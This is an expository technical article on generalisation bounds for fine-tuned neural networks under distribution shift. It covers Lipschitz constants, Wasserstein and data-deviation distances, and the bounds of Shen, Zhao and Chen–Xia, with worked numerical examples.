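# Generalisation bounds for fine-tuned neural networks under distribution shift, and the role of Lipschitz constants

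## What the bounds are made of: loss, distance between datasets, and Lipschitz constants

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the error a trained model will make on data outside its training set. The simplest bounds assume that training and test examples follow the same distribution, so that the same kinds of example occur in both with the same frequency. Fine-tuned neural networks seldom meet that condition, because a developer trains a network on one dataset, adapts it to a second, and then uses it on a third that may differ from both. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. Bounds that allow for distribution shift mostly combine a loss measured on the training data, a distance between datasets, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change when its input changes.

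### Pretraining, fine-tuning and loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function called the activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the correct answers, or labels, for a set of examples. Pretraining on a large and varied dataset, the source data, produces a network *f*. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, the fine-tuning data, and produces a network *g*.

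Often the developer holds the early layers fixed and adapts only the last few. Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretations of Domain Adaptations via Layer Variational Analysis*, write *F* for the adapted layers before fine-tuning and *F* + δ*F* for them afterwards, so the network perturbation δ*F* is the change made by fine-tuning. In one experiment, they train a network to remove noise from speech. The source data, used for pretraining, are 8,000 recorded utterances mixed with five kinds of noise, including trains, the sea and aircraft cabins. The fine-tuning data are between 20 and 400 short segments with crying babies, bells and sirens in the background, and the test data are 100 other utterances with the same three noises. The kinds of noise therefore change between pretraining and fine-tuning, but only the speech changes between fine-tuning and testing.

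A loss function scores one prediction against its label, for instance by the absolute error |*h*(*x*) − *y*| or its square. Training loss is the average loss over the training examples, and test loss is the average over examples held back from training. If three predictions miss their labels by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the average absolute loss is 0.2 and the average squared loss is 0.06.

### What a ceiling guarantees

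An upper bound on test error leaves open how far below it the true error lies. If a classifier's test error is bounded by 0.30, the true error could be 0.30 or 0.02, and a second classifier with a bound of 0.60 could still be better. Comparing bounds is therefore weak evidence about errors, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. Tseng and colleagues note that their bound is large when two datasets are very different, and infer that transfer is then "generally more difficult". That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the bound. A large upper bound only fails to guarantee low error, and proving that transfer is difficult would require a lower bound.

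An upper bound can also be too high to be useful. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.7 is vacuous, because it holds for any classifier. Nearly every bound is also conditional. It may hold only with probability 1 − δ over the random draw of the training sample, or only if the network's Lipschitz constant is no larger than some *K*. Someone who hasn't checked that second condition doesn't know whether the bound applies to their network.

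### Finite samples and changed distributions

Training loss can mislead for two unrelated reasons. For example, a network trained to recognise road signs from 50 daytime photographs might misclassify 3 of them (6%), 10% of all daytime photographs and 40% of night-time photographs. The 4-point difference between the first two rates is the generalisation gap, which exists because the network was fitted to only 50 photographs. The 30-point difference between the last two is a shift gap, which would remain even if the developer had every daytime photograph ever taken.

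Classical learning theory deals with the generalisation gap. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey, give the standard result. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample *S* of *m* independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) - R_S(h) \;\le\; 2\,\widehat{\mathfrak{R}}_S + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here *R*(*h*) is the expected loss, *R*_S(*h*) is the average loss on the sample, and $\widehat{\mathfrak{R}}_S$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available functions could fit random labels. With δ at 5%, the square-root term is 0.41 for 100 examples and 0.041 for 10,000. The formula involves only one distribution.

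Bounds for shifted data need a further term to account for the shift. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives a bound in which this term is a distance between datasets multiplied by Lipschitz constants. The bound also has a Rademacher term and a term in √(log(1/δ)/*n*), which account for the finite sample of *n* examples. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) likewise has one term for the discrepancy between source and target and another for random fluctuation. More source data shrinks the sampling terms but does not reduce a real distance between the distributions.

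### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant Lip(*h*) of a function *h* is the smallest number *K* such that, for every pair of inputs *u* and *v*,

$$\|h(u) - h(v)\| \le K\,\|u - v\|.$$

For a smooth function on an interval, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. The line 3*x* + 1 has constant 3. The function |*x*| has constant 1, even though it has a corner at 0. The function *x*² has constant 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and constant 20 on the interval from 0 to 10, but it has no finite constant on the whole line because it keeps getting steeper. Luo and colleagues point out that the dot-product self-attention at the core of transformer models also has no finite constant valid for all inputs, so any constant for it must be stated with the region of inputs where it holds.

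The Lipschitz constant depends only on the worst pair of inputs. A function that is 0 up to *x* = 1, rises linearly to 1 at *x* = 1.01, and stays there has a Lipschitz constant of 100, although it is flat outside that interval. A classifier with a sharp boundary between two classes has roughly this shape.

For a layer that computes *Wx* + *b*, subtracting the outputs for two inputs *u* and *v* cancels *b* and leaves *W*(*u* − *v*). The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which *W* can stretch a vector, which is the spectral norm of *W*, or its largest singular value. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 has spectral norm 3. Common activations have small constants. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1, and the sigmoid has constant 1/4. Some earlier papers gave 1 for the sigmoid, which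 Luo and colleagues correct.

When one function *h*₂ acts on the output of another, *h*₁, the constants multiply:

$$\|h_2(h_1(u)) - h_2(h_1(v))\| \le \mathrm{Lip}(h_2)\,\|h_1(u) - h_1(v)\| \le \mathrm{Lip}(h_2)\,\mathrm{Lip}(h_1)\,\|u - v\|.$$

Three layers of spectral norm 2, with ReLU activations between them, have a joint Lipschitz constant of at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For twenty such layers, the upper bound is about a million.

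The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the network's true constant, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one linear layer multiplies two coordinates by 2 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 2, each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.2, so the true constant is 0.2, a twentieth of the product.

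Sums obey a similar rule, Lip(*F* + δ*F*) ≤ Lip(*F*) + Lip(δ*F*), so a bound for a pretrained network can be extended to its fine-tuned version. If the pretrained layers have constant 8 and the perturbation has constant 0.5, the fine-tuned layers have constant at most 8.5.

### Sensitive to what?

The Lipschitz constants so far limit how much the output can change when the input changes and the weights are fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and many bounds for it use a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights. In the one-weight network *h*(*x*) = *wx*, with *w* = 3 and *x* = 10, raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while raising the weight by 0.1 raises the output by 1. The Lipschitz constant is |*w*| with respect to the input and |*x*| with respect to the weight, and |*x*| is bounded only if the inputs are.

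The two kinds of constant are connected in a deep network. A theorem in *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025), which concerns fine-tuning only the activations, bounds the change in a network's output by a sum over layers. Each term is the change made inside one layer multiplied by the input constants of all later layers. In the three-layer network with norms of 2, a change of 0.1 in the first layer's output can grow to 0.4 in the network's output, while the same change in the last layer stays at 0.1.

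*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights to bound how much fine-tuning can change the rate at which a language model gives unsafe answers. If this rate is *L*-Lipschitz over a region that contains the weights before and after fine-tuning, it can change by at most *L* times the distance between the two sets of weights. The paper does not estimate *L* and warns that it may be large. If the model always picks its most probable next word, the output jumps when two words change rank, so it is not smooth in the weights. The inequality also limits improvement as much as deterioration, so the paper declines to call it a safety certificate.

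Other results add a sampling term. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) confines the fine-tuned weights to a ball of fixed radius and bounds the excess risk by a sampling term plus a shift term. Excess risk is the expected loss minus the lowest attainable expected loss. The bound in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) involves both a product of layer norms, as in the input constant, and the distance of the weights from their pretrained values. A "small Lipschitz constant" in one paper may therefore have no bearing on the bound in another.

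### Two distances between datasets

A Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is useful only together with a distance that measures how far the inputs have moved. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of material, the Wasserstein distance *W*₁ is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of material times the distance it moves. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, describe it as the minimum expected transport cost, so it is an average.

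Data deviation, the measure that Tseng and colleagues use, is a worst case. For each new example one finds the nearest old example, labels included, and then takes the largest of these distances:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{data}} = \max_i \min_j \|(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i) - (x_j, y_j)\|,$$

where the tilde marks the new data.

Suppose the old inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the new inputs are 0, 1 and 5, and every example has the same label, so that only position matters. The optimal transport plan leaves 0 and 1 in place and moves 2 to 5, so *W*₁ is (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1. The distances from the new points to their nearest old points are 0, 0 and 3, and the data deviation is the largest of these, 3. Adding 997 points at 0 to both sets reduces *W*₁ to 0.003 but leaves the data deviation at 3, because the single outlying point still determines it.

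Data deviation also depends on the direction in which it is measured. In the original example, the distances from each old point to its nearest new point are 0, 0 and 1, so the maximum is 1.

Data deviation, the worst-case measure, can also be smaller than *W*₁. If the new inputs are 0, 0 and 0, each coincides with an old one and the data deviation is zero, but *W*₁ is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 because the proportions have changed. That change can affect the error rate. A network that is wrong at 0 and right at 1 and 2 has an error rate of one third on the old data and is wrong every time on the new. A bound that relies on data deviation must therefore limit the loss on every training example, not just the average loss.

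### Changed inputs and changed labels

Both distances can grow through covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, or concept shift, a change in which labels go with a given input. The two call for different remedies. Suppose a network trained to tell praise from complaint in book reviews is then given reviews of kitchen appliances. Words such as "blender" and "warranty" turn up and "chapter" disappears, which is covariate shift. The phrase "completely unpredictable" may be praise for a thriller but is surely a complaint about an oven, which is concept shift. The network may still classify reviews correctly without having seen "warranty" before, but if it correctly learned from book reviews to treat "unpredictable" as praise, that will lead it to misclassify oven reviews.

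*W*₁ between inputs registers only the covariate shift. Data deviation mixes the two, since it measures distance between examples with their labels attached.

### The common skeleton

Take a source example (*x*, *y*) and a target example (*x*′, *y*′), the target distribution being the one on which the network *h* is meant to perform well. For absolute error, the triangle inequality gives

$$|h(x') - y'| \;\le\; |h(x) - y| + |h(x') - h(x)| + |y - y'|,$$

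and the middle term on the right is at most Lip(*h*) times the distance from *x* to *x*′. Pair off the whole source distribution with the whole target distribution in this way, average over the pairs, and the result is

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \mathrm{Lip}(h) \times \text{distance} + \text{label mismatch}.$$

The bound holds because the loss can rise by at most the Lipschitz constant times the distance between a source example and its paired target example, plus any change due to a difference in their labels. A bound that starts from the training loss instead of the expected source error also needs a term for the generalisation gap.

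Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a version for many kinds of loss, with added constants for how fast the loss changes with the prediction and with the label. For absolute error, both constants are 1. The shortest version, in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), bounds the gap between the two errors by the Lipschitz constant of the loss times the Wasserstein distance. These bounds don't apply directly to a plain count of wrong answers, because the loss for each answer jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between classes, so theorists usually use a smoother loss instead.

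The three-point datasets show how tight the basic bound can be. Suppose the network is *h*(*x*) = 0.2*x*, with Lipschitz constant 0.2, and the old inputs 0, 1 and 2 have labels 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Every prediction is off by 0.1, so the source error is 0.1. Suppose the new inputs 0, 1 and 5 have the same labels. Paired labels then agree, so the label mismatch is zero. The average distance between paired inputs is 1, which gives a bound of 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3. The true target error is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.23. The bound would be 0.7 if it used the data deviation of 3 instead of the average distance.

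Suppose instead that the label at 5 is 1.1, as the old pattern, 0.1 + 0.2*x*, predicts. The network is off by 0.1 everywhere, so the target error is 0.1, no worse than before. But 5 is paired with the old input 2, whose label is 0.5, so the average label mismatch is 0.6/3 = 0.2 and the ceiling rises to 0.5. The rule linking inputs to labels has not changed. The mismatch term is positive only because the paired inputs lie far apart, and it raises the ceiling in a case where the network extrapolates correctly.

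## A network moved unchanged to new data: the Wasserstein bound

In the simplest case of adaptation nothing is adapted: a developer trains a network *h* on source data and uses it as it is on a target distribution. The inequality at the end of the last section covers this case, but its label-mismatch term requires target labels, and a developer with plenty of those could simply measure the error. Shen and colleagues prove a bound in which a different term, λ, takes the place of the mismatch:

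$$\epsilon_t(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_s(h) + 2K\,W_1(\mu_s,\mu_t) + \lambda.$$

Here ε_s and ε_t are the expected errors on the source and target distributions, and μ_s and μ_t are the corresponding distributions of the inputs without labels. The theorem covers binary classification. The network *h* outputs a number between 0 and 1, and its error is the average of |*h*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)|, where *f*(*x*) is the correct output. The network belongs to a class *H* of *K*-Lipschitz predictors. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in *H* attains.

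### The proof

Take two predictors from the class, *h* and *h*′, and let *D*(*x*) = |*h*(*x*) − *h*′(*x*)| be their disagreement at *x*. Moving from *y* to *x* changes each predictor by at most *K* times the distance. The disagreement grows fastest when one output rises while the other falls, so

$$D(x) - D(y) \;\le\; |h(x)-h(y)| + |h'(x)-h'(y)| \;\le\; 2K\,\|x-y\|.$$

The disagreement is therefore 2*K*-Lipschitz.

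The next step passes from single points to averages, through a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

$$W_1(\mu_s,\mu_t) \;=\; \sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\le 1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_s}[\varphi] \Big).$$

The least average distance that probability mass must move equals the largest difference between the averages of a 1-Lipschitz function φ over the two distributions. The bound needs only the fact that this difference is at most that distance. Any transport plan pairs source points with target points, and φ differs within a pair by at most the distance between the two points, so the averages of φ differ by at most the average distance the plan moves mass. Dividing *D* by 2*K* gives a 1-Lipschitz function, so the average disagreement of *h* and *h*′ is at most 2*K*·*W*₁ larger on the target than on the source.

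Labels enter only in the last step. Let *h*\* be the predictor in *H* with the lowest combined error. Two uses of the triangle inequality, with the previous step between them, give

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon_t(h) &\le \epsilon_t(h^*) + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}|h-h^*| \\
&\le \epsilon_t(h^*) + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_s}|h-h^*| + 2K\,W_1 \\
&\le \epsilon_t(h^*) + \epsilon_s(h^*) + \epsilon_s(h) + 2K\,W_1,
\end{aligned}
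$$

and ε_t(*h*\*) + ε_s(*h*\*) is λ. Shen and colleagues assume that one labelling rule *f* holds for both distributions, but the proof doesn't use this. If the rules differ, each error refers to its own rule and λ absorbs the difference.

The three-point example of the last section shows how λ depends on the class *H*. The old inputs 0, 1 and 2 and the new inputs 0, 1 and 5 share the labels 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the network has Lipschitz constant 0.2 and source error 0.1. If *H* contains every function with Lipschitz constant at most 0.2, it includes one that fits all the points by rising from 0.1 to 0.5 between 0 and 2 and staying flat after that. Then λ is 0 and the ceiling is 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. If *H* contains only straight lines with slopes up to 0.2, the best is 0.25 + 0.05*x*, λ is 0.15, and the ceiling rises to 0.65. Both ceilings are above the 0.3 we got from comparing paired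 labels. A richer class lowers λ, but it raises *K* if the extra predictors are steeper.

### From a domain classifier to a transport distance

An older bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, known from their 2010 paper *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, has the same form. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) restate it in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* as the sum of the source error, a divergence between the input distributions, λ and a sampling term. The divergence is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any region where two predictors in *H* disagree. Developers approximate it by training a network, called a domain classifier, to distinguish source inputs from target inputs.

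That divergence often reaches its maximum. If all source inputs are at 0, all target inputs are at 0.01, and *H* contains every threshold rule, then some threshold separates the two points and the divergence is at its maximum. Moving the target inputs to 10 leaves the divergence unchanged but increases *W*₁ from 0.01 to 10. This difference matters when a developer trains a network to bring two distributions together. Shen and colleagues point out that a domain classifier that separates the distributions perfectly provides almost no gradient, while *W*₁ still falls as the distributions approach each other.

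Unlike the older bound, this one requires the Lipschitz condition. Redko, Habrard and Sebban had already proved a Wasserstein bound in 2016, for predictors from a kernel space. Shen and colleagues replaced the kernel-space requirement with the Lipschitz condition, which standard feed-forward networks meet, at least for some *K*. They add that *K* "will not be too large" because developers usually regularise the weights. Regularisation does reduce *K*, but in a deep network the layers' constants still multiply.

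### How high the ceiling is

With *W*₁ = 0.05 and *K* = 2, the shift term is 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2, which could leave a useful guarantee. Raising *K* to 100 increases the term to 10, which makes the bound vacuous whatever the source error and λ are. At *K* = 100, the shift term is under 0.1 only if *W*₁ is below 0.0005.

No proof can remove the factor of 2 for the class as a whole. Suppose that near *x* = 0 the network is 0.5 + 2*x* and the true rule is 0.5 − 2*x*, with all source inputs at 0 and all target inputs at 0.05. The source error is 0, and λ is also 0 because the true rule is 2-Lipschitz and so belongs to the class. At 0.05 the network outputs 0.6 where the correct value is 0.4, so the target error is 0.2, which equals the bound. One *K* accounts for the slope of the network and the other for the slope of the labelling rule.

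Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, reach a similar conclusion about ordinary training, where the learner minimises average loss on the source sample. They bound the excess target loss by the sum of *L*·*W*₁, a sampling term, and the difference between the lowest attainable losses on source and target. Here *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data. In their example the loss is |1 − *xz*|, the learner chooses *x* between 0 and 1, and every source observation is *z* = 1, so training picks *x* = 1. If every target observation is 1.3, the loss is 0.3. Choosing *x* = 1/1.3 would have reduced it to zero, so the excess loss is also 0.3, which equals *L*·*W*₁ with *L* = 1. Linear growth with *W*₁ is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, though a given network on given data may have a much smaller excess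 loss.

Neither *K* nor *W*₁ means much alone, because measuring inputs in units half as large doubles *W*₁ and halves *K*. The ceiling applies to absolute error, not to the share of wrong answers. If the labels are 0 or 1 and the classifier picks whichever is nearer, each wrong answer has an absolute error of at least 0.5, so the share of wrong answers is at most twice the absolute error. A ceiling of 0.3 on absolute error therefore gives a ceiling of 0.6 on the share of wrong answers.

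### The training method

Shen and colleagues used the theorem mainly to motivate a training method. A feature extractor turns each input into a vector of features, and a classifier, trained only on source labels, predicts labels from those features. A third network, the critic, serves as φ in the duality formula. It is trained to give high values to source features and low values to the features of unlabelled target inputs, while a penalty keeps its slope near 1. The difference between its average values on the two sets of features estimates *W*₁. After every five critic updates, they update the extractor once to reduce both the classification loss and the estimated *W*₁. The bound now applies to features, so *K* is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier.

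They tested the method on two standard datasets. The Amazon reviews cover four product types (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances), which gives 12 ordered pairs of source and target. Office-Caltech has images of ten kinds of object from four collections, which also gives 12 pairs. The networks were small, with one or two hidden layers. The table shows average accuracy on the target.

| Training method | Amazon reviews | Office-Caltech |
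|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 77.84% | 85.44% |
| Domain classifier (DANN) | 80.74% | 87.67% |
| Matching average features in a kernel space (MMD) | 81.22% | 92.03% |
| Matching covariances of features (CORAL) | 82.16% | 90.76% |
| Wasserstein critic | 82.43% | 92.74% |

The gains over source training are large, at 4.6 and 7.3 points, but the margins over the best competing method are only 0.27 and 0.71 points. Each method's reported result is also the best from a grid of settings, so the ranking at the top is weak evidence for the Wasserstein distance in particular.

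These experiments test a training method based on the bound, but not the bound's value. Testing the value would require estimating *K* and λ and comparing the bound with the measured error. The training objective also has no term for *K*, so it can fall when the bound does not. For example, if the extractor halves every feature, *W*₁ halves, but a classifier with doubled weights makes the same predictions as before. *K* has then doubled, so the product *K*·*W*₁, which the theorem uses, is unchanged.

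### The unseen term

The main objection to the bound is that λ depends on target labels, which are unavailable in this setting. A developer can estimate the source error and *W*₁, and can bound *K*, but has to assume that λ is small. This assumption may be reasonable for fixed inputs and a rich class of predictors. For example, a person can tell praise from complaint in reviews of both books and ovens, so presumably some function of the text classifies both correctly.

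The assumption is much less safe once training changes the features, because λ then refers to the best predictor that uses those features. An extractor that maps every input to the same vector makes *W*₁ zero and destroys all information about the labels. Such failures can occur even when the classifier separates the source classes and the source error is low, as Zhao and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example.

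Suppose the source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 otherwise. The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 otherwise. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and label 0 elsewhere" labels both correctly, so λ is 0 for a class that contains it. Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so *W*₁ drops from 2 to 0. But source features have label 1 above 1/2, while target features have label 1 below it. For example, the inputs −0.25 and 1.75 both become 0.75, but their labels are 1 and 0 respectively.

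Every classifier using these features is right on one distribution exactly where it is wrong on the other, so its source and target errors add up to 1. Training further to reduce source error therefore increases target error, which reaches 1 when source error is zero. The theorem still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1.

The zero-error classifier jumps at 1/2 and has no finite Lipschitz constant, but a steep ramp behaves almost identically. If the output climbs from 0 to 1 between 0.495 and 0.505, *K* is 100, the source error is 0.0025 and the target error is 0.9975. The bound on the target error is 0.0025 + 0 + 1 = 1.0025. On the original inputs, the shift term for *K* = 100 would have been 2 × 100 × 2 = 400. Alignment reduced that term to 0 but added 1 to the term that cannot be observed, which is enough to make the bound vacuous. In this example, Shen and colleagues' assumption of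 a common labelling rule holds for the inputs but not for the features.

### Unequal class frequencies

The example is artificial, but Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the common situation where the classes occur in different proportions in the source and the target. If the features are perfectly aligned, the source and target error rates sum to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of class proportions. This divergence measures difference on a scale from 0 to 1. With classes split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target, the two error rates sum to at least 0.07.

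Counting predictions directly gives a stronger bound. When the features have the same distribution on the old and new data, the classifier predicts the first class equally often on both. The true frequencies of that class are 0.5 and 0.9, and each error rate is at least the gap between the predicted and true frequencies, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4. Neither argument gives a useful bound for the one-dimensional example, where both classes have frequency one half on the old and new data.

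Zhao and colleagues trained the domain-classifier method on pairs drawn from three digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. They saw the same pattern on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. These results agree with the theory, although the method used a domain classifier rather than a Wasserstein critic. *OT Score* (2025) notes similarly that a bad alignment can reduce *W*₁ to zero with no guarantee for λ. One remedy is to align less strictly. *Incorporating Importance Weighting in Optimal Transport Based Domain Alignment* requires only that target features fall within the natural variation of source features, and reports better results than with exact matching.

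### Measuring the mismatch of labels

Later bounds avoid this objection by replacing λ with a direct measure of how far the labels disagree. Zhao and colleagues themselves use the average of |*f*_S(*x*) − *f*_T(*x*)|, the difference between the source and target labelling rules, taken over source inputs or target inputs, whichever is smaller. This term does not depend on the choice of predictors, and it equals 1 on the aligned features of their example, so the failure is now explicit.

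On the original inputs, the same term depends on how one extends each labelling rule beyond its own data. The source rule is known only between −1 and 0. If one extends it as "label 1 for everything above −1/2", as Zhao and colleagues do, it disagrees with the target rule on half of the target inputs and the term is 1/2. But the source examples don't determine the labels of inputs between 1 and 2, so one could equally extend the source rule there by copying the target rule. If one also extends the target rule to match the source rule on source inputs, the term is 0. Chen and Xia avoid this arbitrariness by comparing labels only between paired source and target examples, which lets them estimate their bound from data.

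Koç, Soen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation and Entanglement*, also work with pairs, using an optimal transport plan to match source predictions to target predictions. Their "entanglement" term is the average distance between the labels of matched predictions. For the classifier with zero source error in the one-dimensional example, that distance is 1 for every pair. They argue that the difficulty is hidden in λ because λ can grow while the network trains. In their experiments, entanglement grows for some combinations of model, dataset and optimiser while target accuracy falls. Computing the term requires target labels, so it can be used to diagnose a failure afterwards but not to guide training.

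Another way to avoid λ is to measure *W*₁ between whole examples, with labels attached, as *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* does. *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift* (2025) states that this joint distance is at most *W*₁ between the inputs plus the average difference between the two labelling rules at the same input. With ordinary distances, that also requires the labelling rule to have a modest Lipschitz constant. Suppose inputs at 0 always have label 0 and inputs at 0.01 always have label 1, and that 99% of the source is at 0 and 99% of the target is at 0.01, with the rest of each at the other point. The labelling rules agree everywhere and *W*₁ between the inputs is 0.0098, but 98% of the examples must change label, so the joint distance is at least 0.98. The second *K* in Shen and colleagues' bound accounts for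 the labelling rule's Lipschitz constant.

### Does *W*₁ predict lost accuracy?

The distance between the old and new data could still be a useful warning sign even where the bound computed from it is vacuous. The most favourable evidence comes from networks that take an unordered set of vectors as input. Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, restate Shen and colleagues' bound for such networks and test it on 2,000 snippets of film reviews, each treated as a collection of word vectors. They sorted the snippets by length into ten bins of 200, trained on the shortest or the longest bin, and measured accuracy on all ten.

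One of their networks averages the transformed word vectors, and its distance between two snippets is itself a transport cost. The other takes the maximum of each coordinate, and its distance is a two-way version of data deviation. *W*₁ between bins, computed from these distances, correlated strongly with the drop in accuracy. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.94 for the averaging network in the two directions, and 0.90 in both directions for the other. This supports the idea that accuracy falls as *W*₁ grows. But the bins lie along a single axis, length, so any quantity that increases with the difference in length would also correlate well. *W*₁ was also rescaled in the plots to match the largest drop in accuracy, so they test the shape of the relation but not the size of the bound.

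*Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) found a weaker relation between distance and accuracy. It compared several transport-based distances between parts of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the accuracy of a simple nearest-neighbour classifier. The strongest correlations were about −0.5, so even the best of these distances accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. The paper attributes this partly to the narrow range of accuracies, from 88% to 94%, which leaves little variation to predict.

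*MASH-Bench* (2026) examines how classifiers of mass-shooting risk transfer between four sources of records. It computes *W*₁ for the year, the number of victims and age, and averages the three. GVA is the furthest from the other sources, at 7.77 to 9.41, compared with 1.66 for the closest pair, and transfer to it fails. The paper concludes that distance alone does not explain the failure, because GVA also records details about the people involved as "Unknown". The average also depends on the units of each feature, and we can't tell from it which part of the shift should matter without knowing the classifier's sensitivity to each feature.

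## A bound whose terms can be estimated from data

The bounds of the last section contain a quantity that no sample can supply. It is either λ or the average disagreement between two labelling rules at inputs where the data fix only one of them. Chen and Xia prove a bound that avoids both. Given labelled samples from the source and the target, a developer can estimate every term that depends on the data:

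$$\epsilon_t(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_s(h) + \mathrm{Lip}(h)\,L'\,S_{\text{cov}} + L\,S_{\text{cpt}}.$$

*S*_cov measures covariate shift as a distance between inputs, and *S*_cpt measures concept shift as a distance between the labels of paired inputs. *L* and *L*′ are Lipschitz constants of the loss. The loss changes by at most *L* times the distance a label moves, and by at most *L*′ times the distance a prediction moves.

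For absolute error, both constants are 1. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is much less convenient because it grows without limit as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches zero. If the output for a two-class problem stays between *a* and 1 − *a*, then *L* is log((1 − *a*)/*a*) and *L*′ is 1/*a*. With *a* = 0.01, these are 4.6 and 100, so the bound multiplies the network's own Lipschitz constant by 100. Chen and Xia use absolute error in their experiments.

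### Why older definitions of concept shift break

The older measure of concept shift, which Zhao and colleagues use, requires applying the source rule to target inputs or the target rule to source inputs. In their one-dimensional example, the measure is 0 or 1/2, depending on how one extends the rules to those inputs.

Chen and Xia prove that the older measure cannot be estimated from data whenever one distribution gives positive probability to a region where the other has none. Suppose one hospital's patients are all between 20 and 60, and 30% of a second hospital's patients are over 60. The first hospital's data are equally consistent with a disease probability of 0 or 1 for everyone over 60. Averaged over the second hospital's patients, these two possibilities differ by 0.3. More data from the first hospital would not narrow this gap, so the measure has no definite value for an estimate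 to approach.

### Pairing nearby inputs

Comparing labels across pairs of inputs, one from each distribution, avoids the problem, because each label then comes from a place where its own distribution has data. Chen and Xia choose the pairs by entropic optimal transport, which adds a penalty to the ordinary transport cost:

$$S_{\text{cov}} = W_\beta(\mu_s,\mu_t) = \min_{\gamma}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\|x_s-x_t\| + \beta\,H(\gamma\,|\,\mu_s\otimes\mu_t)\Big\}.$$

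Here γ is a transport plan, which specifies how often each source input is paired with each target input. The relative entropy *H* is zero if the plan pairs inputs at random and grows as the pairing becomes more selective. The formula gives *W*₁ when β = 0. With a small positive β, the best plan γ\* still puts most of its weight on nearby pairs, but it pairs each input with several from the other distribution.

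The concept shift is then the average, over pairs drawn from γ\*, of the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of labels:

$$S_{\text{cpt}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_s,x_t)\sim\gamma^*}\Big[W_1\big(P_s(y\,|\,x_s),\,P_t(y\,|\,x_t)\big)\Big].$$

If every input has one fixed label, this is the average distance between paired labels. The general form also covers noisy labels, such as when two doctors disagree about the same scan.

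The entropy penalty is needed because ordinary optimal transport can have more than one optimal plan. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the source inputs lie between −1 and 0, the target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and half of each have label 1. Every target input is to the right of every source input, so all plans have the same average distance, 2. One plan pairs inputs with equal labels, for a mismatch of 0, and another pairs inputs with opposite labels, for a mismatch of 1. Any positive β selects random pairing, which has zero entropy penalty and gives *S*_cov = 2 and *S*_cpt = 0.5. More generally, a positive β makes the objective strictly convex, so only one plan minimises it.

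Uniqueness makes the bound looser, because any plan gives a valid bound and the penalty ruled out the one with mismatch 0. A positive β also gives two identical distributions a positive distance, since a plan that pairs each input only with itself is maximally selective. Chen and Xia recommend a small non-zero β as a compromise.

### The proof

The argument extends the triangle inequality of the first section to other losses and to noisy labels. Moving the label changes the loss ℓ(*y*, *h*(*x*)) by at most *L* times the distance moved. Moving the input changes the prediction by at most Lip(*h*) times the distance, and so changes the loss by at most Lip(*h*)·*L*′ times the distance.

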